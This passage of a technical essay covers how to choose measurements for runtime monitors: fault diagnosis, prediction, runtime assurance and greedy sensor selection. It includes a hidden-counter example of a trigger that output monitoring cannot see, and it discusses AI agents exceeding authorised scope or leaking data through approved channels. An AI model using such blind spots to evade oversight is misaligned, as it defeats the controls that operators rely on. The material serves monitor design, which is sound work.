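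In *Sensor Selection and Optimization for Health Assessment of Aerospace Systems*, Maul, Kopasakis and colleagues used the sizes of the changes to choose sensors for the Space Shuttle's main engine. They considered ten candidate sensors and three faults: a leak of nozzle coolant, a loss of efficiency in a high-pressure turbopump, and increased resistance in a fuel injector. They used a detailed engine model to simulate nine levels of each fault, including no fault, for a total of 27 reference cases.

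To score a set of sensors, their program took the readings from a simulated fault and tried to reproduce them with each of the three faults. A good set allowed a close match with the correct fault and only poor matches with the other two. The highest-scoring set had three sensors. One measured the fuel pump's discharge pressure, and another measured the oxidizer turbine's discharge temperature. The third was a pressure sensor, but the one given in the paper's text differs from the one in its table of results.

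Adding more sensors made the score steadily worse. The extra readings weren't independent of the first three, and Maul and colleagues found that they blurred the program's estimate of the fault. A perfect diagnostic program could ignore readings it didn't need, so extra data need not harm diagnosis. The score also averages the mismatches over all the sensors, so a sensor that responds the same way to every fault can lower the score without making the diagnosis worse. The researchers acknowledge that the best set for one diagnostic method may not be the best for another.

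The demonstration was also much easier than monitoring a real engine in flight. It used simulated data from steady operation and never included more than one fault at a time. Three sensors were the best set for separating the three chosen faults, but adding a fourth fault could require a different set.

Maul and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of measurements by separating faults only when they call for different responses. When a live monitor detects that the delivery robot has failed to stop, it can command the brake itself, whether the cause is a blocked camera, a missed obstacle or a wrong plan. If the planner has already commanded the brake, the monitor has to try something else, such as reversing the motor, so it needs to read only the brake command to choose between the two responses. The robot can save the image and the world model for the technician, who needs to know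 what to repair but has much more time to find out.

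## Measurements that predict what the system will do

A fault table helps a technician find out why the robot failed to stop. Someone about to step out of a doorway needs to know whether the robot will brake, and predicting that can take different measurements from those in the fault table.

Suppose the planner commands the brake when the nearest object in the world model is closer than a threshold that depends on the robot's speed. A monitor that reads only the speed and the distance can then predict the next command as well as one that reads everything, because other variables, such as the battery's temperature and the object's colour, don't affect the command.

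A measurement set is sufficient for prediction if, once you know its values, the rest of the state doesn't change the probabilities of future actions:

P(F | M, S) = P(F | M)

In the notation used earlier for activations, I(F; S | M) = 0, where F is the system's actions over a stated period, S is the full state and M is the measurements.

A sufficient set of measurements can still give an uncertain forecast. If the planner picks at random whether to pass a box on the left or right, the best possible forecast is 50% for each, and any set that supports that forecast is sufficient.

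### The smallest summary of a history

A monitor that keeps its past measurements soon has a lot to store, but many different histories lead to the same forecast. *What Is a Macrostate* credits Crutchfield and Young (1989), among others, with a theory that puts two histories in the same group, called a *causal state*, exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states predict as well as the complete history, and that no grouping of histories that predicts equally well uses less memory on average. They also proved that the grouping is unique, apart from histories that have no chance of occurring. The proof relies on the fact that a group containing histories with different forecasts can only give an average of them, which predicts less well. Any grouping that predicts as well as the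 causal states can therefore split them, but can't combine histories from different ones.

Researchers at the University of Oulu, including Steven LaValle, have studied the related problem of how little a robot's software has to remember to do its task. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ring-shaped space divided into regions by coloured gates. Each region has one red gate and one green gate. An observer who learns only the colour of each gate the robot crosses has to judge whether the robot has kept going the same way round. The colours alternate as long as it does, and a repeated colour means it has turned back.

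After 20 crossings there are 2^20, or about a million, possible histories, but the observer needs only four states:

- no crossing yet;
- the last gate was red;
- the last gate was green;
- the robot has already turned back.

An observer who remembers only whether the robot has turned back can answer the question now but can't keep the answer up to date, because updating it requires the color of the last gate. If the next gate is green, the robot has turned back if the last gate was also green, but not if it was red. Sakcak and colleagues therefore call a summary sufficient only if its present value and the next input determine its next value. They show that each task has only one smallest sufficient summary, apart from how its states are named.

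Predicting a robot's actions can take less memory than tracking its surroundings. In another of their examples, a robot in an L-shaped corridor of unknown size moves right until a wall blocks it, then up until a wall blocks it again. The robot has to count its steps to work out its position and the corridor's dimensions, but a monitor can predict its next move just from the number of times a wall has blocked it. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* that a summary that correctly predicts sensor readings may not be the right one for choosing actions. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) applies the same approach to scene graphs, which describe a robot's surroundings as objects and the relations between them.

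### A hidden counter

All these summaries start from a history of measurements, which may lack the variable that matters. Suppose two identical-looking robots repeatedly make the same delivery. Robot A always stops at the delivery point. Robot B has a seven-bit software counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one after each run. When the counter reaches 99, robot B drives past the delivery point on its next run. For the first 99 runs, the two robots produce the same movements and brake commands.

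A monitor that receives only these outputs can't distinguish the robots before the hundredth run. If it initially assigns each robot a 50% probability, it will still do so after 99 runs, because the outputs of each run were equally likely from either robot. It therefore forecasts a 50% chance that the robot will drive past the delivery point on the hundredth run. Neither more precise motion sensors nor delay embedding would help, because the counter affects nothing outside the software until the hundredth run.

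Causal states can't supply information missing from the measurements either, because they only group histories of those measurements. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that prediction uses only the past of the observed process. Their theorems identify the smallest summary of what a monitor has measured, which may not be enough to predict what the machine will do.

Reading the counter solves the problem. After one run, the memory location contains 1 in robot B and still contains 0 in robot A, which doesn't use it. A reading of 99 means that robot B will drive past the delivery point on the next run. But the monitor's designers have to know where the counter is and what the software does when the counter reaches 99. Otherwise, they might mistake it for a harmless maintenance log.

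The outputs become more useful if the monitor knows that it is watching robot B and that the counter resets after every hundredth run. Suppose the monitor starts watching at a random point in the cycle. After k normal runs in a row, the next run has a 1/(100 − k) chance of being abnormal. That is 1% at first, 10% after 90 normal runs and 100% after 99. Once the monitor has seen an abnormal run, it can keep its own count. Shalizi and Crutchfield give the memory needed for a process that repeats every p steps as log₂ p bits. For 100 runs this is 6.6 bits, so the counter needs seven.

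### Longer forecasts

A monitor needs less information about the counter if it only has to predict the next few runs. For the next run, it only needs to know whether the counter is at 99, which takes one bit. For the next three runs, it has to distinguish 97, 98, 99 and everything else, which takes two bits. Seven runs take three bits, and 99 runs take all seven bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe this pattern in general terms. Histories that give the same forecast for the next step may have to be separated as the forecast gets longer.

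The one-bit version works only if something inside the robot recomputes that bit before each run. A monitor that stores only "not at 99" can't predict when this will stop being true, so a monitor that keeps its own tally needs the full count even to predict the next run. This is the same problem as with the observer at the gates.

The brake command is enough to predict what the delivery robot will do in the next few milliseconds. Predicting the next second also requires the robot's speed and the nearby entries in its world model. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot could travel 90 metres in a minute, so predicting that far ahead would require its destination. The monitor would also have to estimate whether anyone will step in the robot's way, because no measurement of the robot can reveal a person who hasn't entered the building yet.

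Information theory limits how much measurements can help with this. They can't remove more uncertainty about the future than they contain themselves:

I(F; M) ≤ H(M)

Three bits of measurements can remove at most three bits of uncertainty about all the robot's future actions. If passers-by keep adding uncertainty, the total will eventually far exceed what any fixed set of measurements could remove. A longer forecast may therefore need more measurements and still be less accurate.

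### Learning and changing surroundings

Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume in their theorems that the probabilities don't change over time, and they say it is unclear how to relax this assumption. A software update could violate it by making the delivery robot brake earlier. The same speed and distance would then lead to a different command, so the monitor would also need to read the software version. If the robot adjusts its braking threshold from experience, the threshold becomes part of the state, and the monitor has to read it too. In a neural network that keeps learning, any of the weights could change, but the monitor needs to track only how the changes affect the actions it has to predict.

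If the corridor gets busier but the planner stays the same, speed and distance still predict the next brake command. But a forecast for the next minute may be wrong, because it depends on how often people appear.

New surroundings can also make a previously irrelevant variable important. Suppose the planner uses an estimate of the floor's grip only when the camera detects water. If engineers choose the measurements using data from dry days, they will find that the estimate never affects braking and leave it out. The remaining measurements will then be insufficient to predict braking on a wet floor.

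### Trading size for accuracy

Even the smallest exact summary may be too large to use, since some processes have infinitely many causal states. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed a way to give up some accuracy for a smaller summary. Let X be everything the monitor could use, Y what it has to predict, and T a summary computed from X. The method looks for the summary that minimises

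I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term measures the summary's size by how much information it keeps about X. The second measures how much information the summary gives about Y, and β is the number of extra bits of size we would accept for one more bit of information about Y.

Suppose the nearest box is 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres away, with equal probability, and the chances that the robot will brake in the next second are 95%, 90%, 10% and 5%. Here are three possible summaries:

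| Summary | Size, I(X; T) | Information about braking, I(T; Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Near (1–2 m) or far (3–4 m) | 1 bit | 0.616 bits |
| Exact distance | 2 bits | 0.622 bits |

The second bit adds almost nothing. Of these three, the formula selects the option of no summary if β is below about 1.6, "near or far" if β is between about 1.6 and 150, and the exact distance if β is higher. As β increases without limit, the best summary keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) relates the method to causal states.

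The formula uses averages, so it can undervalue rare events. Suppose robot B delivers to one of two shelves, chosen at random, and drives past the delivery point once every 100 runs. Knowing the shelf in advance gives 1 bit of information about the next run, while knowing whether the counter is at 99 gives only 0.08 bits on average. A summary containing only the shelf would keep 93% of the available information but predict none of the abnormal runs. If designers need to predict abnormal runs, they should define Y in the formula as whether the next run is abnormal, which makes the shelf irrelevant.

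### Sloppy models

There is some evidence that a few quantities can be enough to predict a complicated system. James Sethna and other researchers call a model *sloppy* if its behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and very little on the rest.

The robot's braking is a simple extreme case. Its deceleration is the brake's force divided by the robot's mass. If the force increases by a small fraction x and the mass by a small fraction y, the deceleration changes by a fraction of about x − y. The square of this change, (x − y)², corresponds to a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The matrix has an eigenvalue of 2 for changes in the ratio of force to mass, which affect braking, and an eigenvalue of 0 for increasing both by the same fraction, which doesn't. One test stop gives the ratio, whereas the force alone, however precisely measured, isn't enough to predict how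 quickly the robot stops.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues had already found this pattern in one model of a biological system. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), they found it in all sixteen others that they took from the literature. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly over many factors of ten. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, its combination of parameters has to change a thousand times as much to have the same effect. They concluded that focusing on individual parameter values may be a very inefficient way to build a useful model. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) also points to examples of sloppy models outside biology.

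Parameters are constants in a model, though, while a monitor mostly measures variables that change. The result suggests that a small set of measurements might be enough to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show this for a robot's planner or a neural network.

A combination that is irrelevant in one situation can also matter in another. Suppose one robot has a mass of 20 kg and a braking force of 20 newtons, and another has 100 kg and 100 newtons. Both brake at 1 metre per second squared, so test stops without a load can't distinguish them. If each then carries a 20 kg parcel at 1.5 metres per second, the light robot needs 2.25 metres to stop and the heavy one needs 1.35, so only the heavy robot would stop before hitting a box 2 metres away.

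Sudden switches can also make an important variable look unimportant. In almost every run, small changes to robot B's counter have no effect, so an analysis of ordinary runs would rank the counter among the least important variables.

### Predicting an action and explaining it

A set of measurements that is sufficient to predict an action may leave out the reason for it. Suppose the world model contains an entry for a box, which could come from a real box or from a reflection in the camera image. If the planner treats both the same way, a summary built to predict the next brake command will group them together. This makes no difference to the person in the doorway, but the technician needs to know whether the box was real.

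A measurement can also predict an action without being part of its cause. If the robot beeps half a second before it brakes, the beep predicts the braking very well, but disconnecting the speaker wouldn't stop the robot from braking. The name "causal states" can be misleading here, because Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a deliberately weak sense, in which one kind of event reliably follows another. To show that the false box caused the stop, an investigator still needs an experiment like the earlier replay.

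Reasoning backwards from an outcome may require a different summary than predicting it. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if you reverse time and group futures by the pasts they imply, you generally get different states, which may need a different amount of memory. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) develop this idea for simulated environments in which developers test AI agents. They distinguish models for studying what an agent can predict from models that run backwards to find the origins of a bad outcome. They also show that using quasi-probabilities, which can be negative, can make a model smaller but harder to interpret. Their results concern models of an agent's environment, but designers of monitors probably face a similar choice between a small summary and one that is easy to interpret.

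NASA's work on autonomous spacecraft also treats prediction and explanation as separate goals. In an example from Rossi and colleagues, a spacecraft skips further plume observations and takes more magnetometer readings because it has reached its limit for stored images. To explain such decisions, their tools show each task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks, and the limits on when each could run. The researchers found that "why" means different things to people in different roles. A flight engineer might be satisfied to learn that the storage was full, while a scientist might want to know why the planner hadn't reserved space for the plumes.

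## Measurements that keep actions within limits

A monitor can keep a system within a limit without predicting or explaining its actions. Suppose the delivery robot must never pass a certain door. Whatever the planner commands, the robot needs time and distance to change its speed, so a monitor that measures its speed and its distance from the door can calculate when to apply the brake without reading the world model.

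In runtime assurance, a simple monitor can override a complex controller before the system crosses a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers can prove the limit will hold without analysing the controller's internal structure. The proof doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller.

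### The robot's safe distance

At 2 metres per second, with a brake that slows it by 1 metre per second squared, the robot takes 2 metres to stop. The monitor has to start braking sooner than that, because it takes time to react and its sensors aren't exact. Let v be the measured speed, t the delay before the brake takes hold, a the braking rate, and e_v and e_d the largest possible errors in speed and distance. The safe distance is

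d = (v + e_v)t + (v + e_v)²/(2a) + e_d

Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds and the errors are at most 0.1 metres per second and 0.1 metres. The robot's true speed could then be 2.1 metres per second, so the monitor has to allow for:

- 2.1 × 0.2 = 0.42 metres of travel during the delay;
- 2.1² / 2 = 2.205 metres of travel while braking;
- 0.1 metres in case the door is closer than the sensor indicates.

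The total is about 2.73 metres. The delay must include the wait for the next reading, the computing time and the brake's response time. The formula assumes the robot doesn't speed up during the delay. If the planner could accelerate it at 1 metre per second squared, the safe distance would be about 3.2 metres, unless engineers fitted a governor to limit the motor's speed.

If the brake has worn and slows the robot by only 0.7 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to about 3.67 metres. A monitor that still used 2.73 metres could let the robot through the door at up to 1.15 metres per second. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn more generally that a physical failure can change how a system moves, and that a backup designed for the undamaged system may no longer work.

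The monitor therefore needs to measure the braking rate. If a test stop from a measured 2 metres per second takes 2 seconds, the rate is between 0.95 and 1.05 metres per second squared, given the possible error in speed. At the lower rate, the safe distance is about 2.84 metres. With the worn brake, the same stop would take almost 3 seconds. The robot would have to repeat the test after picking up a heavy parcel or moving to a different floor.

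The same formula gives a speed limit if the robot has to avoid boxes as well as the door. With a healthy brake and a camera that first detects boxes 2 metres away, the robot can't safely travel faster than about 1.66 metres per second. But if the perception software misses a box, the monitor has no distance to put into the formula.

### Proving that the backup can still recover

A robot 1 metre from the door and moving towards it at 2 metres per second hasn't broken the limit yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that obey a limit now from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can continue to obey it. In their example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit the wall yet but is already outside the safe set.

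The Uber test car was also outside its safe set by the time its software determined that a collision was imminent. It was at most about 24 metres from the pedestrian, less than its stopping distance, so even instant full braking would not have prevented the crash.

The best-known design for runtime assurance is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, gives the main argument that reliability depends less on having several different controllers than on a simple, reliable core.

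For the robot, Simplex would work like this:

1. The planner issues a command.
2. The monitor reads the robot's speed, its distance from the door and the latest measurement of its braking rate.
3. The monitor calculates whether the brake could still stop the robot in time if the planner stayed in control until the next check.
4. If it could, a switch passes on the planner's command. Otherwise, the switch passes on the backup controller's command, which is always full braking.
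5. The backup stays in control until the robot meets a release condition, such as a person resetting it.

The proof works from one check to the next. Suppose that braking now would stop the robot before the door. The monitor lets the planner continue only if it has calculated that braking will still work at the next check. Otherwise it brakes now, which works by assumption. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore never leaves the safe set, provided that the measurements, the braking rate and the equipment are as assumed. A stopped robot with its brake on stays where it is, so a calculation covering a few seconds is enough for all later times.

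An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, but its backup could fly a circle clear of obstacles. A spacecraft's backup could enter a safe orbit. If engineers have no simple formula for the safe set, the monitor can simulate the backup's path from the current state and check that it stays within the limits and ends in one of these safe patterns. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such forecasts become more sensitive to errors as they get longer. A simulation that checks only separate points on the path can also miss a violation between them.

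Engineers can instead calculate the safe set in advance. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a mathematical proof to identify states from which the backup is sure to recover. Such methods often become impractical for systems with many variables, and may find only part of the safe set, which makes the monitor intervene too early. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) add that existing ways of designing backups don't consider a real-time deadline for correcting the system's course.

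Full braking whenever the monitor intervenes would be uncomfortable in a passenger car. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that find the safe command closest to the controller's own, such as a slightly lower speed. These filters intervene more smoothly than a switch but generally need more computing power.

### The aviation standard

Engineers can apply this approach to aircraft by following ASTM's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind, and ASTM still lists the 2021 edition in its 2026 book of standards. The controller can be any function that hasn't gone through the usual aerospace safety process, including one built with machine learning.

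The standard adds an input manager alongside the monitor, switch and backup. The input manager checks data before the monitor uses them, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees or comparing readings from several sensors. It then sends the monitor "the minimum set of assured data" needed for its task. Designers must decide for themselves which data belong in that set.

Designers also have to define two boundaries. The outer boundary is the door, and the inner one is the safe distance in front of it. The backup activates when the robot crosses the inner boundary. If the robot crosses the outer one, runtime assurance has failed. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

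The standard defines coverage as the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can also correct it:

coverage = monitor coverage ∩ backup coverage

If the robot's monitor works on every floor but engineers have proved that its brake works only on dry ones, the coverage is limited to dry floors. Under the standard, operators may rely on runtime assurance only within its coverage. ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

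### Which limits a monitor can check

A monitor can check a limit only if it can recognise a violation. Here, a limit is *monitorable* if every violation shows up in a finite record of measurements. "The robot never exceeds 2 metres per second" is monitorable because one reliable reading of 2.5 metres per second proves a violation. The monitor can catch a violation without proving that the robot will obey the limit forever, which no finite record could prove.

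"The robot eventually returns to its charger" isn't monitorable in this sense. Even if the robot has been away for a month, it might return tomorrow, so no finite record can refute the claim. A record of its return would confirm the claim, and broader definitions of monitorability count confirmation as well as refutation.

Adding a deadline makes the property monitorable. Schumann and colleagues give a rule that their drone must touch down within three minutes of receiving the landing command. Their monitors can report that a rule is valid, not valid or unknown. If the delivery robot has ten minutes to return and is not back after four, the result is unknown. After ten minutes, the monitor can always give a definite answer.

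To enforce the deadline, the backup has to act before the ten minutes are up. If the robot is 45 metres from its charger and travels at 1.5 metres per second, it has to turn back with at least 30 seconds left. Even then, a person could block the corridor and make it late. The monitor can detect every violation of this rule but can't prevent all of them.

A monitor can also miss violations that occur between readings. Suppose it reads the robot's speed every 0.1 seconds and the robot can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second squared. The speed could reach 2.05 metres per second between two consecutive readings of exactly 2. If 2 is a strict limit, the monitor should use a threshold of 1.95, lowered further to allow for sensor error.

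### When the monitor sees only part of the state

To protect the door, the monitor needs functional observability of only one number, the distance to the door minus the safe distance. This is harder when that number depends on something nobody has measured.

Suppose nobody has tested the brake recently, and experience with similar robots suggests a 5% chance that it has worn so much that it slows the robot at only 0.7 metres per second squared. The monitor could allow for this by braking at 3.67 metres. This keeps the guarantee, but there is a 95% chance that it stops the robot almost a metre earlier than necessary.

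*Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) describes a monitor that uses the expected risk instead. It weights the risk of each history that could have produced its observations by that history's probability, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. In one example, an aircraft is coming in to land while an imperfect perception system reports the positions of vehicles moving on the ground. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with time, but Torfah presents a method with polynomial complexity for a common class of models.

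If the robot waits until 2.73 metres to brake, the risk of passing the door is up to 5%, because one robot in twenty has a worn brake and could fail to stop in time. A monitor with a 1% threshold would therefore brake at 3.67 metres, while one with a 10% threshold would wait until 2.73 metres. Using a risk threshold limits the probability of passing the door but doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop in time, and the limit is reliable only if the 5% estimate is accurate.

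### Collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, overrides the controller, in this case the pilot, when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system locates the aircraft with GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks motion from on-board sensors. It builds a profile of the highest ground ahead and constantly recalculates the path a recovery would take. If that path would hit the ground, the system starts the recovery. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16's recovery is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity.

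The system must also check whether its inputs are working. Its requirements forbid a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a navigation fault might otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. They also forbid a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor points out that Auto GCAS can't act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

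Acting too early can also make the system useless. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

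In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that testing included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were independent and representative, a true failure rate above about 0.18% would be unlikely. The published counts of real rescues differ slightly:

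| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* | 12 | 13 |

Both counts start in late 2014. Before the system entered service, Edwards Air Force Base published a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than forecast. But the counts come from the system's developers and don't include crashes it failed to prevent or recoveries that were unnecessary. They show that the system works in real emergencies, but not how often it fails.

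### Limits for software agents

The robot's door and the ground below an F-16 are simple physical boundaries, but harm from a software agent often has no such boundary. An agent that emails a customer's file to a competitor uses the same program and sends the same amount of data as one that emails it to the company's accountant, but could do serious damage. The agent also doesn't approach the harm gradually, as a robot does when it crosses the last 3 metres to a door. A single email can disclose an entire database. The Department of Defense guidebook includes runtime assurance among its methods, but its scope excludes business systems that don't physically act.

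Some limits on software are as simple as the door, though. Suppose an agent with a $500 budget has spent $460, has a $20 payment pending, and tries to buy something for $30. The total would be $510, so the monitor blocks the purchase, whatever the agent's reason for it. The monitor has to count the pending payment because the agent has already committed to it, just as the robot's monitor has to account for the braking delay. Operators can also restrict the agent to certain network addresses, or let it read a payroll file but not change it. The monitor can often block an action before it has any effect, so there is no stopping distance to allow for.

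Refusing an action can be unsafe. If an agent is halfway through moving records between two databases, stopping it may leave both incomplete. The backup controller then has to finish the move or undo it, and the designers have to show that it can do so from any point in the move. They can't show this if the agent can delete the only copy of a record.

A spending limit also caps a loss without preventing it, since the agent could spend the full $500 on the wrong parts. And permitted actions can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read a confidential file and post on a public website could publish the file. The monitor could block all posts once the agent has read anything confidential. This takes only one bit of memory, but it would block harmless posts too.

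These limits also work only if every action passes through the monitor. An approved website might forward data to an unapproved address, and AI companies have already reported agents that acted outside their authorised scope.

Limits on permissions, spending and network access are still worthwhile because they take few measurements and reduce the damage an agent can do, even when nobody understands its reasons. But they can't stop an agent from misleading a customer in an email it is allowed to send. To catch that, a monitor has to judge what the email says, and nobody has a formula for how close a sentence is to being misleading.

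## How to search for the smallest sufficient set

A test for sufficiency can reject a bad set of measurements, but a designer still has to choose which sets to try. The delivery robot has so few sensors that you can check every combination by hand. A larger machine may have hundreds of candidate measurements, which makes the search itself a hard problem.

### The selection problem

Number the candidate measurements from 1 to n. Candidate i has a cost cᵢ, which might be in money, milliseconds or bytes. A value function V(S) scores how well a set S answers the chosen question. The designer can look for the most value within a budget B:

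maximise V(S) subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ B

or for the cheapest set that reaches a required level q:

minimise Σ cᵢ subject to V(S) ≥ q

Both sums run over the members of S. If every cost is 1 and q is the value of a complete answer, the second problem gives the smallest sufficient set. The value function depends on the question:

| Question | Possible value function |
|---|---|
| What state is the system in? | Rank of the observability matrix, or accuracy of the estimates |
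| Which fault does it have? | Number of pairs of faults that the set separates |
| What will it do next? | Bits of information about its future actions |
| Will it stay within its limits? | How short a safe distance the measurements allow |

A single score for a set of sensors can hide how poorly the set estimates some variables. In their review of sensor selection, Maul and colleagues note that the best sensors for estimating one variable may not be the best for another. One remedy they describe is to score each set by the variable it estimates worst.

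### Too many subsets to check

A list of 100 candidate measurements has 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, subsets. A computer that scored a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all. There are about 5.4 × 10^20 subsets of exactly 20 measurements, and scoring only those would still take about 17,000 years.

A cleverer algorithm might not have to check every possible set, but researchers have proved limits on what an efficient algorithm could achieve. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs assume that certain well-known problems have no efficient solution, as most computer scientists believe.

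*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys these results. A linear system with n variables typically has n natural patterns of change. If none of the measured variables takes part in a pattern, the monitor can't detect it. The designer therefore needs the smallest set of variables that includes at least one from every pattern, which is a form of the set-covering problem. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set smaller than log n times the minimum, up to a constant factor, and a simple step-by-step method achieves this bound. The survey states this for actuators, but the same mathematics applies to sensors.

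The worst case seems to be rare. In tests on random networks of up to 100 variables, the step-by-step method never needed more than two variables, and one was enough in over 99% of cases.

Recovering a single function of the state can take fewer sensors than recovering all of it, but the smallest set can be much harder to find. Ballotta and colleagues describe the problem of choosing the fewest actuators that can drive a system to one target state. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a certain factor of the minimum size, and that factor grows faster than any power of log n. Swapping the rows and columns of the system's matrices turns this into the problem of choosing the fewest sensors that reveal one function of the state, so the same limit applies.

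Minimising the error of the estimates is hard too. In *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack*, Ye, Woodford and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose sensors for a Kalman filter, the standard program for estimating a state from noisy readings. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the best possible for every system, even if the systems are stable and all sensors cost the same. A good algorithm may still exist for a particular system.

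### Choosing one sensor at a time

*Greedy selection* starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate that raises V the most. Choosing 20 sensors from 100 this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 evaluations.

It works well when measurements have diminishing returns. A second thermometer on the robot's battery, for example, usually adds less than the first. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*. It means that for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any candidate i outside T,

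V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ≥ V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T).

Suppose V also starts at zero and never falls when you add a sensor. Let V* be the best value possible with k sensors. Adding the whole best set would close the gap between the current value and V*. Because returns diminish, one of those sensors would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of V*.

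In *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, Crowley and Esnaola (2024) give the guaranteed share of the best value for k sensors as 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k. This is 75% for two sensors and 64% for 20, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows. Krause (2012) states in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant share for the selection problem studied there.

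Crowley and Esnaola proved that the guarantee holds for the information that noisy readings give about a network's state, if the state and the noise follow normal distributions. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) extends this kind of result to problems with infinitely many unknowns, such as the temperature at every point of a surface. It also uses a faster version of the greedy search, called lazy greedy. A candidate's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so its last calculated gain is an upper limit. The program can skip any candidate whose limit is below another's current gain.

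Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, studied the related problem of where to put sensors in a space such as a building. They choose the locations that together give the most information about the locations without sensors. A common alternative is to put sensors where readings are most uncertain, but a spot beside a draughty door might have very uncertain temperatures that reveal little about other rooms. Krause and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-complete, so no efficient way to find it is known. In an earlier paper with the same title, Guestrin, Krause and Singh gave an efficient method that achieves at least roughly 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best value. The information measure suits choosing a few locations from many, because it falls to zero when every location has a sensor and there is nothing left to predict.

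If measurements use different amounts of a limited resource, such as time, a designer can choose them by value per unit of that resource, but the chosen set can be worth much less than the best one. Suppose a monitor has 100 milliseconds. One reading takes 1 millisecond and has a value of 2, and another takes all 100 and has a value of 100. A designer who chooses by value per millisecond takes the first reading and has too little time left for the second. The designer should therefore also compare the chosen set with the best single measurement that fits within the limit.

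### Six faults and three sensors

Suppose a machine has six possible faults and three candidate sensors:

- Sensor A detects faults 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Sensor B detects faults 1, 2 and 5.
- Sensor C detects faults 3, 4 and 6.

Greedy selection takes A first because it detects the most faults. B then adds only fault 5 and C adds only fault 6, so greedy selection ends up with all three sensors, even though B and C alone detect all six faults.

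With a budget of two sensors, greedy selection detects five of the six faults, or 83%, above the guaranteed 75%. The guarantee limits the value lost with a fixed number of sensors, but greedy selection may still use more sensors than necessary to reach full coverage.

After greedy selection, the designer can fix this example with little extra computation by removing each sensor in turn and checking whether the others still detect every fault. A turns out to be unnecessary, and dropping it leaves the best set. To tell faults apart as well as detect them, the designer can run the same search on pairs of faults, as in the robot's fault table.

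### The 14-bus power grid

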